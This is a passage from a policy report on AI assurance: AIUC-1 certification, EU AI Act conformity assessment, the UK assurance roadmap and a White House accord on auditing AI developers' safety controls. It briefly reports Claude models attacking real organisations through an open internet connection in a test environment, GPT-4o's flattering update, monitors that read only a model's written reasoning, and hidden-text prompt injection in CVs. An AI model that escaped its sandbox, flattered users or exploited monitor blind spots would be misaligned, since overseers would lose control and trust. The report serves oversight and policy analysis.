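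Other insurers could provide more independent evidence. Munich Re sells cover that pays out if a model falls below an agreed accuracy, and Armilla bases its underwriting on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. If insurers with no stake in AIUC-1 charged less to cover certified agents, they would be risking their own money on the certificate's value. A discount that AIUC offers on its own policies is weaker evidence because it also helps sell certificates.

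### The AICPA's partnership and BSI's services

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

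The combination makes sense for a retailer buying a refund assistant. The accountant would check that managers approve changes to the refund limit, and the tests would show whether a customer can get past the limit. The partnership also gives AIUC-1 the backing of an established professional body. But the accountant's independence covers only the accountant's own checks. Zeltser's main objection still applies as long as AIUC tests the agents, issues their certificates and sells the insurance.

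More firms are offering AIUC-1 audits. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February. It had also been the first certifier that ANAB accredited for ISO 42001. Sensiba (2026) moved from provisional to full accreditation in November. Suppliers benefit from the choice, but auditors may then compete on speed and leniency, as Zeltser fears.

BSI, which is Britain's national standards body and also sells certification services, now offers AIUC-1 certification. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes this as credible, independent evidence that agents are ready for business use. One of BSI's own assessments checks a supplier's claims about an AI system's performance, bias and robustness. Another uses measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose to test language models that a company has adapted for its own use.

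A measured result for a particular system is closer to what the retailer needs than a certificate for the supplier's AI management. But a supplier can choose an easy claim to meet, such as the refund assistant's accuracy on returns within 30 days, so the retailer should ask for the test questions and compare them with its own customers' questions.

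## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes CV-screening software as high-risk. It will soon bar companies from selling such software in the EU until they have completed a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law's requirements. By contrast, a company that sells a refund assistant can decide whether to get it certified.

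The AI Act follows a method the EU already uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. The law sets out in general terms what a product must achieve, and technical standards supply the detail. The maker checks the product, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. National authorities can later inspect anything on sale and order its withdrawal. Under the Act, the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

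### What applies in December 2026

No provider has to complete a conformity assessment under the Act yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The dates below come from that law (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) and from a timeline last updated in October 2026 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

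| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies and on general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and a duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on sale before August |
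| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the assessment procedure, but the procedure has no practical effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply.

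The Act also makes a concession for systems already on sale. A CV-screening system launched in November 2027 can stay on the market without an assessment until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The concession gives providers a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes. Few could avoid them for long if their system uses another company's language model, because the supplier will eventually retire the model, and replacing it would probably count as a significant change.

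### A CV-screening system on its way to market

Suppose a provider's software uses a rented language model to read CVs, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and shows a recruiter the top 20. The provider must first determine whether the software is high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. The Act exempts some tools in the high-risk areas it lists if they do only a minor task, such as converting CVs to a common format, but never if they profile people, as this one does. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Employers in New York City, by contrast, can decide without telling anyone that the city's audit law does not cover their tool. The Commission released draft guidelines on classification in June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *EU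 AI Act* (2026).

The provider then has to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider lists the foreseeable risks to applicants, reduces them, and tests the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand. The Act doesn't specify these thresholds, so the provider might decide that the software may reject at most 5% of the applicants whom expert recruiters would have shortlisted. By the 3/n rule, it would need to test the software on about 60 such applicants, with none rejected, to support that claim. It would need another 60 from each group, such as women over 50, for which it wants to claim the same limit.

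Under the data governance rules, training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will score. The provider must also look for biases and correct them, which may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, that EU privacy law normally restricts. The Omnibus lets providers use such data if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and requires them to delete it afterwards. It also extends this permission to deployers, so an employer could check its own results. This could help with the missing data that weakened New York's audits, though applicants may still decline to give their details.

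The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For the CV software, robustness could mean that an unusual page layout does not lower the score. Cybersecurity includes resistance to attacks that manipulate the model, such as an instruction to rank the applicant first, hidden in white text on a white page. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, so they give a buyer more information about accuracy than an AIUC-1 certificate does.

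The provider needs help from the company that supplies the language model to do all of this, so the Act requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The Omnibus makes a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. For banks, guidance only recommends asking suppliers for such information.

All of this goes into the technical documentation, along with the system's design, its test results, its logging and how a person can overrule it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures covering design, testing, data, changes to the system, incident reports and who is responsible for each. For the company that sells the CV software, one procedure might require running the whole test set before every release and name the manager who can stop the release.

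The provider can then assess the system itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows compliance, and that it developed and monitors the system as the documents describe. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim, adds a CE mark (in digital form for software) and registers the system. It must keep the documents for ten years. If it breaks the high-risk rules, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

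### Who carries out the assessment

The Act does not require anyone outside the company to examine the CV software before it goes on sale, and the same is true of most high-risk uses the Act lists. A notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, is involved only in the cases below.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's equivalent specifications; otherwise usually a notified body |
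| The other seven listed areas: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

A notified body has more powers than the auditors described so far. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, can ask for the training and test data, and can run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unconvincing. It must be independent of the provider, and a public authority supervises it.

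Adding AI to a product does not by itself mean that a notified body must assess it. If the law on a product lets the manufacturer assess it by applying standards, the Omnibus confirms that the manufacturer may still do so, but only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. Standards covering all these requirements do not currently exist.

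### Harmonised standards

Harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them must show by other means that its approach is good enough.

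The standards are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research. The quality management standard, EN 18286, appeared first, after circulating as the draft prEN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its reference in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. The other standards were still in development that month. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, among others.

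EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its work, and mainly supports the Act's article on quality management. A company that sells CV software can use it to show that someone is responsible for bias testing, but the company still has no harmonised standard for how to test for bias or how accurate the software should be. CEN-CENELEC wrote that EN 18286 "changes everything", which is hard to accept without other standards alongside it. It does have a legal status in the EU that the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard lacks.

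The delay matters most for biometric systems. If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027, and the Commission has not issued specifications in their place, all providers of those systems will need a notified body instead of assessing themselves. For CV software the assessment route stays the same, but providers have to work out what the law's general terms require. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

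Standards also raise a question of legitimacy, because private bodies write documents with legal effect. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission how it reviews the writing of the standards and how open and inclusive that process is. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman called for more openness, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The companies that will have to meet the standards have the most reason to pay experts to help write them, much as certified companies help to shape AIUC-1.

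### The supply of notified bodies

The best evidence that notified bodies are in short supply is that legislators cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment frameworks as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules in the Omnibus. The Omnibus also includes measures to increase the supply. For example, a body that already assesses medical devices can apply once for designation under both laws where the device rules allow it. Some existing bodies can assess the AI in such products before they are separately designated under the Act, if an authority has already checked their competence and independence.

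Those notified bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules for products begin. If many apply near the deadline and each application takes more than six months, makers of AI medical devices could face a queue. Most providers, including those of hiring software, would avoid it because they assess their own systems, but this means job applicants lose the protection of an outside check.

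### After the sale

The provider must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs, following a monitoring plan that is part of the technical documentation. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for this plan. The Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt the plan to their organisation.

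For the CV software, the provider might compare scores with recruiters' decisions each month and check whether selection rates differ between groups. It can often detect a problem that no single customer could. If 40 employers each receive 25 applications a year from Asian women, one employer has too few to measure a disparity, but the provider has 1,000. The provider would also have to check each employer's results separately, since pooled figures can hide a problem at one company. Employers may be reluctant to share the data.

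A provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a hiring system unlawfully rejected every applicant over 50, the provider would have to report it. But discrimination has no obvious moment of failure, unlike a crash, so the deadline only helps if monitoring finds the pattern. Reports normally go to a national authority, but they go to the Commission's AI Office if the same company or corporate group developed both the hiring system and the general-purpose model it uses.

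The employer, as deployer, has duties of its own. It must follow the instructions for use, give competent staff the authority to oversee the system, make sure any data it supplies is suitable, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using the system. If it sees a serious problem, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the software. Employers that are public bodies, or private companies providing public services, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use, but other private employers, such as supermarkets, do not have to.

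An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. If its human resources department uses a general chatbot to rank applicants, the employer may have turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one and taken on all the provider's duties. The company behind the chatbot would normally have to help with documents and testing, but under the Omnibus it is exempt if it has clearly said that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored those terms would have to do the assessment without that help.

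### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The table applies this definition to the CV software.

| What happens | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The provider retrains the model each quarter, within limits set out in the first assessment | No |
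| The provider corrects a display fault that has no effect on scores | No |
| The provider switches to a different language model without having planned for it, and error rates change | Yes, if this affects compliance |
| The provider starts selling the software for dismissals, having assessed it only for recruitment | Yes |
| The job market changes and the unchanged software becomes less accurate | No, but monitoring should detect it |

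Planned changes work much like the change control plans for medical devices in the United States, except that no regulator approves the plan for the CV software. The provider writes the plan, decides whether a later change falls within it, and repeats the assessment itself if the change does not. A national authority can check those decisions later, even without a complaint.

### Can a method for stable products work for AI?

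Critics can argue that conformity assessment suits products that are finished when they leave the factory. A lift maker tests a design and installs a thousand copies, and the result stays valid until the design changes. Even the Omnibus refers to "individual units" of the same "type and model" of AI system, but a provider that runs CV software on its own servers may have only one copy, which it changes every few weeks. An assessment of that software could be out of date within a month. Frequent reassessment would be expensive, and a provider might delay a useful correction to avoid it. The software's performance can also decline when nobody has changed it.

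Makers of medical software already work under conformity assessment. Notified bodies examine how a maker controls changes as well as the device itself, so the maker can update its software without repeating the whole assessment each time. The AI Act likewise requires a quality management system and a monitoring plan, and it allows for planned changes.

This reply is convincing for changes the provider controls, but less so for a rented model, because some suppliers document no fixed version. If the supplier changes the model under the same name, the provider may not know there is anything to assess. The comparison with medical devices is also imperfect, because many device makers answer to a notified body, whereas the provider of the CV software judges its own changes.

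A provider that judges small updates separately can miss their combined effect, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Suppose ten updates each lower the CV software's accuracy by half a percentage point, taking it from 90% to 85%. By the formula used earlier for small declines, detecting the first drop would take about 58,000 test cases per version, so the provider would probably miss it and the later ones. Detecting the full five-point drop would take only about 680 per version. A provider should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally assessed as well as with the previous one.

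### What compliance costs

Estimates of the cost are rough and count different things. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A Korean news report, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), gives about €29,300 per system a year. This is close to the €29,277 in a 2021 study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues, which assumed a system that cost €170,000 to develop. That figure covered data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The study estimated the cost of a new quality management system separately, at €193,000 to €330,000.

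On those assumptions, a start-up with one product would spend about €222,000 to €359,000 in its first year, more than it spent developing the product. A company with ten products would spend about €49,000 to €62,000 on each, and one that already had a suitable quality system would pay much less. The study predates both the final Act and today's language-model products, so the difference between small and large companies is more informative than the amounts.

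The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies with no partner or linked companies meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. The savings depend on guidelines that the Commission has to write. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has bought time while leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The delay has some value if the missing standards arrive before December 2027, because without them each small provider would have to pay for its own interpretation of the same requirements.

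## Outside auditors for AI developers: the UK roadmap and the White House accord

Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. Britain and the United States have each tried to get more outside checking without passing a law. In September 2025 the British government published a plan to improve the supply of competent assessors by raising the quality of the firms and people who sell AI assurance. A year later, the White House created demand for assessors by persuading six AI companies to promise to hire outside auditors.

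### Britain's market for AI assurance

The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that AI assurance firms added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, after subtracting what they bought from other businesses. It forecasts more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes the barriers to wider use of AI. That would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the forecast is more an ambition than a prediction.

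These figures are a poor measure of independent checking. The roadmap counts over 524 companies and an estimated 12,500 workers in the market, but elsewhere it gives the number of UK-based assurance firms as 161, and it describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. The £1.01 billion probably includes companies that sell software for customers to test their own models, even if those companies never examine anyone else's system.

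The roadmap names four problems. The first is quality, because buyers cannot easily tell a good assessor from a bad one. Some organisations certify people's skills in AI assurance, but none of them has accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use metrics that could cause harm.

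Skills are also scarce. An assessor may need to know about machine learning, law, governance and technical standards. Research done for the government with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train AI auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

The third problem is access to information. Companies may refuse to share training data for commercial reasons, or may never have kept orderly records of how their system works. They can also share too much and expose themselves to a security breach. How much an assessor needs depends on the job. Checking whether a manager approved each release requires the approval records, while looking for a fault hidden in a model may require its parameters. One technical answer is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an assessor can run tests without taking a copy of the model. The UK's AI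 Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one.

The last problem is a lack of innovation. Existing test methods may not suit more capable AI, and assurance firms have little commercial incentive to develop new ones. The government responded with an £11 million fund, which was due to open for applications in spring 2026.

### Why Britain did not start with firms

The UK government considered three ways to raise quality. It excluded the certification of AI products, such as AIUC-1 certification for agents, from the roadmap.

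| Approach | Who or what gets approval | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | An individual assessor | Buyers can see that a firm's staff are qualified | It needs courses and qualifications that hardly exist yet |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms would offer more consistent services | It is slow and costly, and good practice is still changing |
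| Accreditation | An assurance firm | Firms gain credibility at home and abroad | Firms do very different work, and few standards exist to judge it by |

Firms sign the contracts and write the reports, but accrediting them is difficult because their work varies so much. One firm may attack chatbots, another may calculate impact ratios for hiring tools, and a third may read committee minutes. A test of competence that covered all three would have to be very general. According to the roadmap, the most practical version for now would be to certify a firm's management system. That would show that the firm works consistently, but not that its tests catch serious faults.

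Process certification could give a false impression that experts agree on the right method. It might also discourage firms from improving a certified method. The government drew a lesson from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

The government therefore began with individuals, following the model of the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for people who work in computer security. The government asked a consortium of professional and standards bodies to use its first year to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assessors need, and identify the information they need from clients. A professional certificate or register would come later, perhaps starting with auditors.

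This order makes sense given how few standards existed, but it does not address the main conflict of interest, because even a well-qualified auditor works for a firm that wants its client to come back. Training might have prevented the impossible ratios in New York's hiring audits, which were errors of arithmetic. It would be less likely to stop an auditor who understands a problem from describing it too gently. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), published two months before the roadmap, called existing assurance work fragmented and largely ad hoc, which is a problem of common standards as much as of individual skill.

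The consortium started work in June 2026, so its first-year tasks run until mid-2027. A company hiring an AI auditor today cannot ask for a qualification that the consortium has approved. The government has also changed since the roadmap came out. The official website now labels the document as published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, but this label neither withdraws nor renews the policy. The consortium could finish a voluntary code with little help from the new ministers, but the roadmap's promise to explore ways of getting companies to share information with assessors depends on them much more.

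### The four layers of the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

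The accord sets out "four layers of controls and audits", which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. A company might have a monitor that stops a test whenever a model contacts an outside server without permission.

1. The company runs internal controls, such as this monitor, to track its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways.
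2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. It might try to reach a harmless outside server and see whether the monitor reacts.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

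The arrangement resembles a bank's three lines of defence, with an outside auditor added. The second layer alone might have prevented the Claude models' attacks on real organisations, because a team that tried to open a web page from inside the test environment would have found the open internet connection within a minute.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replaces it in the list of companies.

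| What each company has promised | By when |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a target, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

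The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards that those auditors would check are due. An auditor who starts early could object to a vague standard while the company can still change it, but one who helps write the standard then has to judge their own work. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has anything to report because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. However, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding.

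The accord has not yet produced an audit that anyone can judge, and the hiring deadline is weeks away. The closest work so far is METR's investigation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. It is narrower than the third layer because METR is investigating particular failures, while the accord calls for checking whether a company's controls work in general.

### What the auditor would check, and who could do it

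"Operating as intended" is a weak criterion if the company alone decides what it intends. Suppose an auditor stages 1,000 forbidden actions and the monitor catches 920. The monitor passes if the company intended to catch 90% of them, but fails if it intended to catch 99%. A company can therefore improve its audit result by setting a lower target. Management certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 have the same weakness, but it matters more here because these controls are meant to stop models that could help someone make a weapon.

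The accord also doesn't define who may do the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of independence and no rules for conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour established, accredited firms, but the third layer does omit all three. Another auditor's article, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also calls for rules, partly so that careless auditors cannot undercut careful ones.

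Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who are used to examining controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically competent to do the other's job. An accountant could confirm that a company reviewed every alert from its monitor but not notice that the monitor reads only the model's written reasoning. A technical evaluator might spot that weakness but never ask whether anyone reads the alerts at weekends.

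The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose either, but the company should not be able to count every outside contractor as one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes some outside assessments as a way for developers to get extra expertise or staff during busy periods of testing. A laboratory that runs a developer's biology tests does useful work, but it is operating one of the controls in the first layer, so someone else has to check whether that control works.

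Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed stricter terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, an AI company could not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. The evaluator would keep full editorial control and disclose its methods, its findings and the kind of access it had. Each company would use several evaluators and let them say where they disagreed with each other or with its staff.

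These conditions would exclude the most obvious conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's own detailed rules, known as AEF-1, still leave large gaps. According to Bak-Coleman, they cover evaluators who work for the company, but not those who recently did or who have a job offer from it. They also allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could still count as independent after giving shares in the company to a sister and taking funding from a relative who invested in it, while hoping for a job there.

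Some of these gaps are easy to close. For instance, evaluators could disclose job offers and wait a year before joining a company they had assessed. The hardest problem to fix is that evaluators hope to be invited back. They know that a harsh report may mean no access to the next model, which puts pressure on them even if the developer makes no threats. Requiring companies to keep an evaluator for three years, whatever it finds, would weaken that pressure but not remove it.

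### Access, publication and bad news

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models by sending them questions before release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues that this cannot reveal risks that depend on how a company uses and governs its models internally. It recommends giving evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. At a minimum, they would examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned. The work would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

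The heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had publicly supported embedding evaluators before the accord. The accord's third layer is much less demanding. It contains nothing about access, so a company could give its auditor only a set of policies and an afternoon of interviews. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether even Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

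Good access does not guarantee a useful result either, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) indicates. An evaluator with two months' access to every log still has to decide which logs to read and what would count as a serious failure. If the report describes only what the evaluator was allowed to see, readers can tell that the company cooperated but not whether its controls work.

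The four layers also do not require anyone to publish anything. Reports go to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems. Suppose the auditor finds in March that the monitor misses a fifth of forbidden connections, and a new model is due in April. The committee could delay the model, release it with extra staff watching, or decide the risk is acceptable. All three might count as dealing with the problem, and the company would not have to tell the government or its customers which it chose.

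### How financial audit differs

Financial audit is the usual model for this kind of oversight because companies have long paid outsiders to check claims that investors rely on. It has several features that the accord lacks.

Listed companies in the United States prepare their accounts under common accounting rules, and an auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow them. Auditors may disagree about the value of a factory, but the company cannot write its own definition of profit. Auditors can also check many claims against records the company does not control, such as by asking a bank to confirm the company's reported balance. Nobody outside an AI company can confirm in the same way that its model cannot help build a weapon.

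The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. For example, it says the scope of New York's hiring law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. These warnings imply that a scheme should identify the harms first and then choose tests for them. The accord's examples are mostly of catastrophic or criminal misuse. An auditor who kept to them would not have looked for the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, although the word "alignment" is broad enough to include it.

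The Center's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, says that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in new expertise, but still find it hard to build tests that measure what they are supposed to measure. People also disagree about which risks matter and how they might arise. Accountants had centuries of practice in bookkeeping before the law required audits, whereas AI auditors would have to develop their criteria while using them.

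Liability is another difference. Investors who lose money because of false accounts can, in some circumstances, sue the auditor who approved them. To see why that matters, suppose an AI company's audit earns the auditor $2 million in profit a year for five years, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing the client at once by 40 percentage points. Being honest then costs the auditor $4 million on average. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of coming to light, the auditor would need to expect a loss of more than $80 million from exposure before honesty became the cheaper choice:

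$4 million / 0.05 = $80 million

Professional pride and the fear of losing other clients also keep auditors honest, so the sum overstates the temptation. But many AI assessors are small, which, as Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out, makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. A firm with $3 million in the bank cannot pay $80 million in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than it would a large accounting firm.

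Financial auditors are also supervised, though this supervision was added late. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The Act also barred those auditors from providing clients with services such as designing financial systems, and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and setting the fee.

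Companies also pay for their own financial audits, where the rules around the payment provide the protection, so payment by the client does not by itself make the accord's third layer worthless. The signatories could copy one of those rules immediately by letting the accord's existing committee of independent directors, not the managers who run the controls, choose and dismiss the auditor. Creating an inspector of auditors would be harder, because it would take a government or a professional body with the power to punish its members, and Britain's consortium is still some way from creating one.

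### Proposals for compulsory audits in the United States

Several proposals from 2026 would fill some of these gaps by law. The Illinois legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits of developers of the most powerful models. On 4 June two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. ML Strategies, a lobbying firm, calls it the first comprehensive federal framework for AI proposed in Congress. The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years.

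The draft would have specialised bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) audit large developers twice a year. States would license them, according to *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Licensing would answer the objection that anyone can call themselves an auditor. The draft would also shield IVOs from liability. This has a practical justification, because few small firms could get insurance against a catastrophe caused by a model they had approved. But liability is one of the main reasons financial auditors are strict, so without it the states would have to inspect IVOs closely and take licences away from lenient ones.

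*The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a narrower-sounding bill whose text was available by July, defines a "frontier AI framework" as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor can check a developer against a written framework, though the result again depends on how demanding the framework is.

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, compares what would happen after a bad result under different proposals. Under the federal draft, attorneys general could ask a court to stop a deployment. Anthropic has proposed that the government should be able to block or deter a model's release if outside assessors find an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's proposal gives the government only an advisory role. Fathom also wants IVOs to examine models with their own tools, which it likens to crash-testing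 a car. That goes further than the accord, under which an auditor could report that the company's own tests took place as planned.

In California, two legislators announced in June that they would make their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, work together to set standards for outside assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that under an earlier version of SB 813, companies could choose to have an independent organisation certify that they met a higher standard of care, for example in protecting children, and would get some protection from lawsuits in return. That protection could persuade companies to take part without being required to. But if the certifier were lenient, an injured child's family would lose part of its claim and get little safety in exchange.

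### The case for voluntary schemes

Speed is the strongest argument for a voluntary agreement, because a model that can break into real companies' systems may do harm long before legislators agree on how to audit its developer. The six companies signed the accord in September and must hire auditors by the end of the year, whereas the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest.

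Lawmakers also do not yet know what to require. The British government worried that certifying methods too early would suggest a consensus that did not exist, and a law could do the same on a larger scale. If six companies try different kinds of audit for a year, legislators can see which ones find problems. The accord leaves open the possibility of eventually turning its measures into law. But legislators can learn from the audits only if they see the results, so private reports to board committees would not help them.

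A company may also be more open with an assessor who is there to help. Engineers who expect a fine for each fault have a reason to hide faults. Kim and colleagues prefer the word "assurance" to "auditing" partly because it suggests work a company might choose to have done. Confidentiality probably helped Singapore's pilot attract volunteers, but it also meant that outsiders learned little.

The main weakness of a voluntary scheme is that a company can stop cooperating when cooperation hurts its business. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the deal as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A signatory that delays a release on its auditor's advice could fall months behind a rival, and neither the accord nor the December deadlines penalise ignoring that advice. A developer that never signed does not have to hire an auditor.

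Making audits compulsory would not be enough, as New York's weak enforcement of its hiring audits shows. A voluntary audit with a named auditor, a published scope and an uncensored report could give the public more information than a compulsory one that nobody checks. The signatories can offer such audits without waiting for Congress. But under the accord as written, a company could also claim to have kept its promise if it hired an unnamed firm to review one control and never published the result.
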